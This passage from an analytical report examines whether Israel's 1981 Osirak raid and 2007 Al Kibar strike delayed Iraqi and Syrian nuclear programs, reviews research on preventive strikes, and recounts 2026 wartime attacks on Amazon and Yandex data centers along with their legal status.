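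The claim that the raid brought Iraq closer to a bomb is the hardest to prove. Reiter argues mainly that the raid caused no substantial delay, and says more cautiously that it may have sped the program up. A column in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, as saying that "there is no evidence" the raid delayed Iraq's program and that it "may actually have accelerated it". In 1981 Betts had predicted that the attack would increase interest in nuclear weapons across the Arab world. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021) describes a State Department intelligence assessment which concluded that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have done more harm than good.

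In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid set off a weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. She concludes that such attacks can make a country more dangerous in the long run. Her study has better Iraqi evidence than most earlier work, including the scientists' own recollections, though these may make their early work sound more innocent than it was.

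### The case that the raid bought ten years

Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam had no bomb in 1991. During the Kuwait crisis, Israeli officials and scientists told reporters that without the raid, Osirak would already have made enough plutonium for nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the Gulf War easier, and Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing". Ford credits it with giving Israel at least five to ten years of relief, but adds that it may have strengthened Iraq's desire for the bomb. Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years.

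Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's most capable defender, explains how it could have caused such a delay. Losing Osirak forced Iraq to turn to enrichment, where it ran into scientific and supply problems it never overcame. Iraq might otherwise have spent the money for enrichment on secret plutonium reactors. Tamsett also thinks the attack drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy.

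Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than most experts thought. There is also little sign that Iraq would have built a secret reactor sooner without the raid. Project 182 began only after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, and it depended partly on parts from the wreck.

Reiter is less convincing on foreign suppliers. He finds it puzzling that the raid made them more careful, since it revealed nothing new about Iraq's plans. But the CIA observed in 1983 that Saddam had responded to the attack by appealing for help in getting nuclear weapons for the Arabs, which had made Western suppliers "more aware" of the risk of selling to Iraq. The extra caution did not achieve much, since Iraq went on to buy centrifuge technology from West Germany and other equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia.

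### Iraq with the raid and without it

After the raid, Iraq began a secret program in September 1981, made slow progress until about 1987 and had one working centrifuge by August 1990. Estimating when it would have had a bomb means assuming that Saddam did not invade Kuwait, foreign companies kept selling to him, nobody discovered the plants, and the designers finished their work while the centrifuges were producing uranium. On those assumptions, Iraq would have had material for a first weapon between 1993 and 1995, and Fields thinks it could well have had a nuclear capability by the middle or late 1990s.

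The usual fear is that, without the raid, Iraq would have used Osirak to get a bomb in the 1980s. That would have required the reactor to start roughly on schedule, around the end of 1981, which is doubtful because the war with Iran had already driven foreign technicians away once. If it had started then, it would have made 8 kilograms of plutonium by about the end of 1985 at the rate Iraqi scientists expected, by about 1989 at the CIA's lower rate, or by the end of 1982 at the higher Israeli rate.

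The French technicians and the inspectors must also miss what is happening, or Iraq must find a way to keep the reactor running after France cuts off the fuel. Iraq then needs a working bomb design. Reiter points out that thousands of people had not finished one by 1991, so a much smaller staff was unlikely to have done it sooner. A defender of the strike could answer that Saddam would have hired more designers once he had plutonium. Even so, Iraq gets a weapon this way before 1991 only if all these conditions are met.

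Osirak's fuel might have mattered more than its plutonium. The contract allowed Iraq to hold roughly twice as much weapons-grade uranium as France had delivered by June 1981. If the reactor had survived and France had kept supplying it, Saddam could have had more of this uranium in August 1990 and might have needed few centrifuges or none. This is probably the best argument for the raid. But France might well have switched to the lower-grade Caramel fuel during the 1980s, as it decided to do for any rebuilt reactor. Fuel from a working reactor would also have been dangerously radioactive and partly used up. And without the secret program, Iraq would have had fewer people able to turn the uranium into a bomb.

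The most uncertain assumption is what Saddam would have done without the raid, once Osirak proved a disappointment. If he would have started a secret program in 1981 anyway, the raid destroyed a reactor without hastening that program, so it probably caused some delay. If he would have waited until inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak, a secret program might have begun several years later, and the raid moved the bomb closer. Khadduri's account and the timing of Jafar's release favor the later start. Saddam's private remarks in 1979 suggest that he would probably have tried eventually.

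Iraq would therefore probably have had no bomb in January 1991 even without the raid, so the claim that the raid kept Iraq from getting one before the Gulf War is weak. The raid more likely than not brought Iraq closer to a weapon by 1990 than it would otherwise have been, though this depends heavily on a guess about Saddam.

Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that even a modest delay was enough, because the Gulf War and the inspections then stopped Saddam for good. His argument is sound if the raid did delay the program. If the raid sped the program up instead, it made the coalition more likely to face a nuclear-armed Iraq, and that didn't happen because Saddam invaded Kuwait before his centrifuges were ready.

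## Why did Syria's program stop when Iraq's went on?

Three months after the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb in secret. Nobody has found a similar order from Bashar al-Assad after September 2007. Nor has anyone found a second secret reactor, an enrichment plant or separated plutonium, even though Syria's new government has been helping inspectors since Assad fell in December 2024. Inspectors did find the fuel for the reactor that Israel destroyed, hidden behind walls. Syria's program stopped in the sense that it built nothing new that anyone knows of, but Assad may not have given it up.

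### Four years of denial

After Syrian crews buried the ruins of Al Kibar, Assad's government spent years disputing what had been there. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, on 23 June 2008, and their samples contained many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the agency replied in February 2009 that their characteristics made this unlikely. Syria also argued that its safeguards agreement did not cover the building because it had been a conventional military one. The agency replied that the agreement contains no such exception. According to NTI, Syria claimed that the pumps at the site and its reported attempts to buy graphite and barium sulfate had civilian, non-nuclear purposes.

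The agency also asked to visit three other sites that it thought were connected with the reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security identified them as Masyaf, Marj as-Sultan and Iskandariyah. Syria refused, and after August 2009 it stopped answering the agency's letters. In June 2011, two weeks after the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, its board found Syria in noncompliance with its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors did not gain any further access through the referral.

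Syria's obstruction of inspectors, though suspicious, is poor evidence that nuclear work continued. Saddam could safely let inspectors into Tuwaitha after 1981 because Iraq had declared Osirak, and their visits helped hide the new program. Assad could not do the same, because any honest answer about Al Kibar would have confirmed that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement, whether or not anyone was still working on a reactor.

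### The death of General Suleiman

The project also lost General Mohammed Suleiman, who had reportedly run it, when he was killed at Tartus in August 2008, eleven months after the raid. Israel had never acknowledged killing him. In September 2026 Ehud Olmert, who was prime minister when Suleiman died, said that Israeli naval commandos had slipped ashore, shot him three times and escaped undetected, according to Ynet's *Israel assassinated top Assad nuclear adviser in daring commando operation* (2026).

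Suleiman worked outside the regular defense establishment, through a body that Israeli military intelligence called "General Suleiman's shadow army". An American embassy cable sent two days after the killing said he had managed "special projects" for Assad that even senior commanders may not have known about. Al Majalla, which quotes the cable, adds that the IAEA has not established who oversaw the nuclear work afterward. When so few people know about a project, losing its manager could do lasting damage.

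But there is no sign that General Suleiman had begun to rebuild anything in those eleven months. Israel had other reasons to want him dead, since he helped move weapons from Iran to Hezbollah. The public evidence doesn't show whether the killing prevented a restart or removed the manager of a project that was already over.

### A store outside Damascus

An uprising against Assad began in March 2011 and grew into a civil war. The jihadist group Islamic State controlled the area around Al Kibar from 2015 to 2017. Outside analysts worried at the time about an alleged 50 tonnes of natural uranium that nobody could locate. In 2026, inspectors found 55 tonnes, close to the estimate, in finished fuel rods near Damascus, far from the reactor. The rods may have been moved during the war.

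Assad's government relaxed a little in its last year, letting the IAEA take samples in 2024 at the three related places. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that some of the uranium particles found at one of them were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. After Assad's fall, the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, went much further. In June 2025 he agreed to unrestricted access at four locations, including Al Kibar, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*. The fuel store was not on the agency's list because Syria had not yet reported it.

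Israel already knew about the store. Two Israeli officials told Axios that Assad's government had kept material from the Al Kibar project at a place called Site 99, and that the Israeli military bombed its entrances shortly after the government fell, to stop anyone from getting in. The bombing came 17 years after the 2007 raid and sealed in part of what that raid had left intact, but did not destroy it.

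For more than a year, American and Israeli officials discussed what to do next. Israel threatened to bomb the site again if the nuclear material stayed there or if Syria tried to reach it. An American official played this down, saying the Israelis were never on the verge of an attack. When Washington raised the matter in Damascus, Syrian officials said they had not known the material was there, which is believable given how few people Assad had told.

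In the summer of 2026 Israel detected movement near the site and suspected that the new government was trying to get at the uranium, perhaps with Turkish help. The Trump administration asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA. On 17 July Syria wrote to the agency about the uranium, and inspectors reached it in August.

Israel's threat may have made Syria cooperate sooner, but it is hard to know how much sooner. Syria's new rulers had their own reasons to cooperate, because they wanted foreign governments to accept them and were also helping to dispose of Assad's chemical weapons.

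### Removal or safeguards

Reports conflict on what will happen to the uranium. In August, American and Israeli officials told Axios that Syria and the IAEA had signed an agreement to remove it, and that they hoped to finish before the end of the year. A week later Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said at a press conference with Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the uranium "remains in Syrian national custody". Axios noted that al-Shaibani did not mention sending it abroad. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that he suggested Syria might use it in a peaceful nuclear program.

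Both accounts could be accurate if the agreement was only to take the uranium out of Site 99, not out of Syria. Or the American official may have described what Washington wanted as though Syria had already accepted it. Grossi's remarks support the Syrian version. Liechtenstein reports that Grossi, asked on 7 September whether the uranium would leave the country, said this was for the Syrian government to decide and the agency was not asking for either outcome. A week later Syria repeated that the uranium would stay in the country under IAEA safeguards, according to Shorouk News' *سوريا* (2026).

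In mid-September, the uranium was still in Syria under IAEA camera surveillance, and no one had announced a date for moving it. The new government had also filed the accounting reports and design information that Assad's government had withheld (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*).

The immediate danger is small. Natural uranium is only weakly radioactive, so it would be a poor choice for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, though Axios reported that it could be used in one. Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told Liechtenstein that a covert program could turn the uranium metal into plutonium. The program would need a much larger reactor than Syria's only known one, a 30-kilowatt research reactor bought from China in the early 1990s.

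On 9 September the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in noncompliance. No state objected to the resolution, which came from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The board encouraged Syria to continue excavating Al Kibar and asked Grossi for updates. In *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (2026), Syria's state news agency, SANA, welcomed the end of a 15-year dispute.

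The board closed the file because the new government had cooperated, although investigators had not worked out the program's whole history. Britain's representative, Farrey, told the board there was still "a wider story to be told". She also asked Syria to adopt an additional protocol, which carries wider reporting duties. The European Union urged the same in the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026). Without a protocol, inspectors in Syria depend heavily on the goodwill of whoever governs the country.

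### Why Assad kept the fuel

The 55 tonnes of rods Syria had kept were about one full load for a reactor copied from Yongbyon. It had also kept a large quantity of graphite, the other bulky material such a reactor needs. Syria would have had little use for either if it had firmly decided never to build another reactor.

Syria may also have kept the fuel for less ambitious reasons. It is hard to get rid of 73 tonnes of uranium metal secretly, and handing it to inspectors would have meant admitting to the program. While the IAEA was asking questions, the safest course may have been to wall it up and say nothing. After the civil war began, Assad had more urgent problems.

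The graphite is harder to explain this way. It has ordinary industrial uses and is not nuclear material, so Syria could have sold it or passed it off as something else. Keeping it suggests somebody thought it might be useful again. But the disorder Grossi found at the uranium store suggests people had abandoned the place, and anyone about to restart the program would probably have looked after the fuel better.

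Assad seems to have kept the option of a second reactor but not acted on it. That conclusion could change if inspectors learn when Syria made the fuel rods, but nobody has recovered the technical records. If the fuel plant kept working after the raid in September 2007, the raid stopped less of the program than it appears to have.

Assad may never have meant to build a Syrian bomb. In *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026), Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, says he sees "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria. He suggests that the reactor may have been intended to make plutonium for North Korea, perhaps for sale to someone else. An adviser to Israel's National Security Council claimed in 2008 that Iran was to receive a share of the plutonium, but the Bush administration did not endorse the claim.

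As Kelley says, no one has found Syrian work on a warhead. But Syria had its own fuel plant, and the IAEA connects another site with planned reprocessing, so Syria was preparing to do much of the work at home. That makes a purely North Korean project less likely, although Syria could have separated the plutonium and then exported it. If Kelley is right and the project was North Korea's, Assad had no Syrian bomb program to resume, and the comparison with Iraq is much less useful.

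### Iraq and Syria side by side

Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and ran Israeli military intelligence during the 2007 one, later wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* rightly objects that this leaves out Iraq's secret program. Iraq did not rebuild Osirak, but it put thousands of people to work on another way of getting a bomb.

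The two countries differed in many ways that could explain why one went on and the other did not.

| | Iraq after June 1981 | Syria after September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign builders | France did not rebuild the reactor, but firms in several countries sold Iraq enrichment equipment | North Korea had designed the reactor, and some North Korean help reportedly continued |
| Expertise at home | Physicists and engineers who could run a program of their own | A civilian atomic commission, a fuel plant and specialists who each knew one part of the project |
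| Money | Oil income, with an expensive war to pay for | A smaller economy, with reported but unconfirmed Iranian funding |
| Exposure | CIA saw no weapons program in 1983 | IAEA investigation from 2008, and Israeli agents close to the leadership |
| Threat of another raid | Begin's public promise | No public promise, but Israel struck Syria repeatedly during the civil war |
| Leader's resolve | An order to build a bomb | No known order |
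| Later wars | War with Iran until 1988, Gulf War in 1991 | Civil war from 2011 |

Civil war probably helps explain why Syria built nothing in the decade after the uprising began. Iraq started its secret program during its war with Iran, but Saddam still controlled most of his country and its factories. Assad lost whole provinces, including the one where the reactor had stood. The war can't explain why Syria built nothing at first, because the uprising began three and a half years after the raid.

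But three and a half years is a short time in which to judge a nuclear program. Two years after the Osirak raid, Saddam had already given his order, yet the CIA saw no sign of a program in Iraq, and Iraqi work went slowly until about 1987. A similar Syrian effort could have been little more than a plan when the uprising began, so the absence of a known program was weak evidence that Syria had none. The evidence is stronger now that inspectors have had access and found no trace of one, though Syria's new rulers did not know about Site 99 and there may be more they don't know about.

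Both leaders had good reason to expect a second raid, so fear of one cannot be the main difference. Saddam responded by spreading the work across sites that Israel could not find. The leaders may have differed in how confident they were that hiding would work. France had sold Osirak openly, and Israel had not needed exceptional spying to find it, so Saddam could believe that a secret plant would survive.

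Assad had already tried secrecy. Syria had disguised the building and sent messages by courier, but Israel still obtained photographs from inside. In February 2008 a car bomb in Damascus killed Imad Mughniyeh, a senior Hezbollah commander, in what *The Washington Post* later described as a joint operation by the CIA and Mossad. Suleiman died six months later. Al Majalla points out that the strike on the reactor and the two deaths all came within eleven months, and that each involved matters that were supposed to be top secret. A leader who had seen this would have had trouble trusting anyone to hide a second reactor, though no record of Assad's thinking confirms that he did.

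Syria depended heavily on North Korea, but that alone may not explain why its program stopped. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said in August 2026 that North Korea had supplied "the most important part" of the expertise and design, while Syria provided the site, security and infrastructure. But Iraq's program went on after it lost its foreign builder, and Syria may not have lost North Korea's help. American officials said in April 2008 that North Korean assistance had continued after the raid, though they did not make clear what it consisted of. It may have been help with clearing up the bombed reactor, which is very different from agreeing to build another.

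The two countries differed more clearly in what each could do without its reactor's builder. Iraq had people who could choose a new technical route and assemble a program around it, even if they did so slowly and wastefully. Another former director at the Syrian center said that staff went to the reactor for particular jobs and learned nothing beyond their own fields. This helped secrecy but would have left few Syrians able to design a reactor. In the 1980s the IAEA helped Syria set up a pilot plant near Homs that extracted uranium concentrate from phosphoric acid, and Syria later made reactor fuel, but neither skill would have enabled it to build a reactor or a centrifuge.

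Syria would also have found it harder than Iraq had to buy the technology for enriching uranium. Iraq bought centrifuge technology in West Germany in the 1980s, when export controls were loose. By 2007 governments had tightened those controls, and the Pakistani network that sold centrifuges to Libya had collapsed.

Money probably mattered less than skill, though nobody has published accounts that would settle the question. Iraq expanded its program while paying for a long war, so a determined government can find the money. But Syria had less to spend, and if Iran did pay for Al Kibar, a second reactor would have depended on Iran paying again.

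The leader's resolve may be the most important factor, and it is the hardest to measure. Saddam's is well documented in captured records and in the recollections of scientists who worked for him, but there is no comparable evidence for Assad. He may have wanted a bomb badly and seen no way of getting one, so it would be circular to infer that he cared less about it from Syria's failure to rebuild, and then use that to explain why Syria did not rebuild.

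Iraq had more expertise than Syria, a better chance of hiding its work and a leader known to want the bomb, so comparing the two countries isn't enough to separate the effects of these three factors. That would take a third case, such as a country that had the engineers and the determination but had lost its secrecy. Syria's weak domestic expertise is the best documented of the three, and it would have been a serious obstacle whatever Assad wanted.

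### Studies of many strikes

Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attackers have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons on more than a dozen occasions since 1941. Many of these attacks came during wars already under way. Iran raided Tuwaitha in 1980, for example, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr later in the same war.

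Some of this research examines why governments attack nuclear programs. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They expected states to act when a rival's bomb would threaten them most, so they looked at whether the two countries had fought before, how far their foreign policies diverged and how autocratic the rival was.

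Fuhrmann and Kreps' results supported the idea that threat matters most. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers, who would accept serious consequences if they feared the other state enough. A history of violent conflict was one of the stronger predictors, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran that part of the analysis with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This confirms the calculation but does not test whether the cases had been classified correctly. The data also end in 2000, so they leave out Al Kibar.

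A study of why states attack nuclear programs cannot show whether the attacks work, but it does show why counting successes can mislead. If governments bomb the programs that frighten them most, those programs may belong to unusually determined leaders and be more likely to continue after a strike, so a simple count would make bombing look less effective than it is. Attackers may also choose programs with one obvious target that they can destroy, which would make bombing look more effective than it is.

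*Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. It defines an attack as state-sanctioned force against facilities related to a weapons program, intended to delay the bomb. The strikes on Osirak and Al Kibar both fit this definition, as do wartime raids.

Counting wartime raids enlarges the small sample of strikes, but the effect of any one of them is harder to isolate. In 1991, for example, Iraq's defeat and the inspections did much more to end its program than the bombing of Tuwaitha. Peacetime raids on a single site are easier to study, but there have been very few. Even then, anyone judging the result has to estimate what the program would have done without the attack, and adding more cases does not remove the need for that estimate.

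Programs also differ in what an attacker can destroy. Osirak was a research reactor that might one day have supported a bomb, in a country that had not yet organized a weapons program. A state that is already mastering every step from ore to fissile material can lose more in a raid, but it also has more people who know how to rebuild what was lost. The average effect of strikes across both kinds of program would therefore be a poor guide to the effect on either kind.

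In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their research to Iran. They asked whether Israel or the United States was likely to bomb Iran's facilities, and whether force would significantly affect its ability to build a weapon. The strikes that began in June 2025 answered the first question. The second was still open in September 2026, when inspectors had not yet returned to the bombed sites.

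### When losing one site stops a program

The cases of Iraq and Syria suggest five conditions under which losing one site could stop a program. Because these conditions are inferred from two examples, they are better treated as a checklist than as rules.

1. The site is a bottleneck, and the program has no other route within reach. Al Kibar seems to have met this condition, since no one has found Syrian enrichment work. Osirak met it only for a time, because Iraq could turn to enrichment.
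2. The program cannot replace the site with its own people, and no outsider will build another. Iraq's scientists could not rebuild Osirak either, but they could start something different. Syria had relied on North Korea for the most difficult parts.
3. The government doubts that it can hide a replacement. Saddam thought Iraq could deceive the inspectors and was right for almost ten years. Assad had much less reason for confidence.
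4. The leader does not want the weapon enough to accept a slower, costlier and riskier way of getting it. Saddam plainly did. Assad's view is unknown.
5. Something else holds the program back after the first few years. Sanctions and inspectors did this in Iraq after 1991, and the civil war probably did it in Syria after 2011.

A program can stop without meeting all five conditions. It may stop because a determined leader has no engineers, or because the leader of a country with many engineers loses interest. The fifth condition matters most when the others are weak, because people can learn and foreign suppliers can change their minds.

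An attacker can learn something about the first two conditions beforehand by studying what a country buys, whom it trains and who is helping it. It has far less evidence of how much the leader wants the weapon, and the raid itself may change that. Saddam's program lacked direction before Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981, so a good analyst that May might have underestimated how hard Iraq would try in September.

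## What happened when data centers were attacked in 2026?

No government is known to have bombed a training cluster to stop an AI project. The nearest evidence comes from two wars in 2026, in which Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers. These buildings house the computers that run banking apps, websites and AI models. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks as a new front in war. Most of the sites were used for ordinary commercial computing, but two of the Russian sites also housed machines for training AI.

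### The first strikes in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that hosted American bases, and on 1 March its drones hit buildings owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the company first said that "objects" had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE), causing sparks and fire. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts the attack before dawn, perhaps because someone mistook Pacific time for local time.

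Amazon took nearly 36 hours to mention drones, according to the technology news site The Stack. It then said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE, and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to put out fires caused further damage.

About 60 AWS services failed in the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists banking, payments, delivery apps and business software among the services disrupted. An attacker may be able to cause such a failure without hitting the computers, because data centers depend on cooling units and generators that stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said that disabling some of the chillers could take a site fully offline.

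Amazon had designed its network to survive the loss of a building. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that AWS divides its data centers into 39 regions, each with at least three "availability zones". The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, and data centers can take over one another's work. This protects customers well against a fire or a power cut at one site. On 1 March, however, two of the three zones in the UAE failed. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that the usual backups could not handle damage to several sites at once.

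Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, while Chan calls it localized and limited. Chan's description fits the known failures better, because most affected customers were in the Gulf and earlier software faults at AWS had caused much wider outages.

### Bahrain from March to July

Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. In April a second zone there failed and the whole region went offline. Amazon said on 30 April that neither the Bahrain region nor the UAE region could support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that Amazon had stopped billing for both regions and that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

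Iran also threatened sites it had not yet hit. Its Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It separately threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center planned for Abu Dhabi and backed by OpenAI and other companies.

Fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. It called the attack retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* reported the next day that neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed this. Amazon's status page showed the Bahrain region as unavailable, but the region had been unavailable for months.

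Better evidence came a week later. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guard had released detailed satellite photographs of damage at two data centers, in Zallaq and Askar. Independent images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellite showed damage in the same places. ACLED, which monitors conflicts, recorded strikes on 18 and 21 July against a Bahraini telecom company's data center that hosted AWS services, and on 22 and 24 July against Amazon's own site at Zallaq.

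So Iran did hit the data centers, but it probably exaggerated in its announcement. If it had destroyed Amazon's main hub on 21 July, it would have had little reason to attack an Amazon site on each of the later dates. ACLED's dates also suggest a campaign of about a week rather than a single act of revenge for Darkhovin.

The United States also attacked a data center in Iran. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN article, describes the attack as a response to Iran's strikes and includes it in a count of at least five data centers hit in the Gulf region by early August. The article dates the first attack on Amazon in Bahrain to 30 April, but the damage there began in March, and 30 April was the date of Amazon's update.

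### What Amazon could not restore

Amazon gave its fullest account of the losses on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes. It could not restore any data that customers had stored only in the UAE zone where it had first reported sparks and fire, and it was still working on the other two UAE zones. It also could not restore any data stored only in its Bahrain region. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, quotes the company as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

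The losses were worse in Bahrain than in the UAE, even though the first drone in Bahrain only landed nearby. Repeated attacks are the obvious explanation, but it is unclear how much of the data was lost in the spring and how much in July.

Amazon's "unable to restore" statement was about data, but some accounts apply it to buildings, as does the headline of Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Amazon said that it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and remained committed to Bahrain, where it promised another update in early 2027. Haranas reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the slow recovery. The continuing danger of attack is a more likely reason.

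Most customers restored backups in other regions or copied the data they could still reach before the losses became permanent (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The strikes put buildings out of use for many months but permanently destroyed only data that had no copy elsewhere. An AI developer can likewise copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another site.

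In September UAE officials were also revising their plans for unbuilt AI data centers because of the attacks. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

### The strikes on Yandex

The attacks in Russia and Ukraine came closer to AI training. In late September, Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and equipment belonging to two large telecom companies. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

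Ukraine then attacked Yandex, a technology company often called Russia's Google. Ukrainian drones hit its data centers at Sasovo on the night of 7 October, in the Kaluga region on 9 October and at Vladimir on 11 October. The attacks shut down two of Yandex's six data centers in Russia and disabled part of another. President Volodymyr Zelensky acknowledged the campaign, saying, "We always respond in kind."

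The effects spread far beyond Yandex, whose cloud division had about 64,000 customers. People across Russia had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and some users of Yandex's payment service could not access their money. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports problems at an airport in St. Petersburg and with glucose monitors used by people with diabetes. Taxi and food apps also failed in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, none of which was at war with Ukraine.

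Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, describes the attacks as part of a wider Ukrainian effort to damage Russia's economy. Within days, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

Two of the damaged Yandex sites housed supercomputers that the company used to train AI. Sasovo reportedly had two, and Vladimir had the third, called Galushkin. Accounts of what happened to these machines conflict. In mid-October, specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three seriously. The cooling systems drew in outside air and could have carried soot into the electronics. Cleaning might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years because they were hard to get.

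On 26 October Yandex said it had moved all three supercomputers and that they were unharmed. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was setting them up at new locations and would keep using them to train language models. Yandex had a strong commercial reason to play down the damage. But its account is somewhat more credible than the specialists' estimates of what smoke might have done, because it knew the state of its own machines.

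Yandex's supercomputers were undamaged but still offline more than two weeks after the last of the three strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The attacks also added to the problems of Russia's AI industry, which was already short of chips and electricity, as The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) points out.

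Yandex recovered its data faster than Amazon did. By 10 November it had restored about 97 percent of the cloud customer data affected by the strikes, but the rest was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). On 2 December the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that users of Yandex's file storage service could again open 99.99 percent of their files.

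### When a data center is a lawful target

Iran's main justification was that Amazon worked for the American military. After the March strikes, Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In July, Iran again said that it had attacked Amazon because the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Darkhovin may explain why Iran fired the missiles when it did, and the military connection may explain why it chose that target.

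Amazon does have ties to the American military through a Pentagon cloud computing contract, worth up to $9 billion, that it shares with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. News organizations also reported that American forces had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war with Iran. But a cloud company can run a customer's work in many places, so none of this shows that the damaged buildings in Bahrain or the UAE were used for military work. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

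The legal objection to the Osirak raid was that Israel had no right to use force at all. Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may hit. The usual test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use effectively contributes to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Any other building is civilian, and attacking it is forbidden. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but governments widely treat this test as binding on everyone.

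Under this test, a commercial data center can become a lawful target if an army relies on it, even if banks and hospitals do too. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that a site could hold military data while also serving commercial customers, and that nothing on the outside would show this. Responsible Statecraft argues that the United States made civilian computing in the Gulf inseparable from its military operations, and that Iran's choice of targets resulted from this.

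That argument explains Iran's reasoning better than it justifies the strikes. An attacker has to judge whether the particular building is a military objective, rather than judging the company that owns it. It also has to call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The Fars wording is a problem for Iran because a government that bombs a building to find out what the building does has not first established that it is a military objective. Iran might have had better intelligence than it published. Lawyers also disagree about how far lost data and interrupted services, which were much of the damage in these attacks, count as civilian harm.

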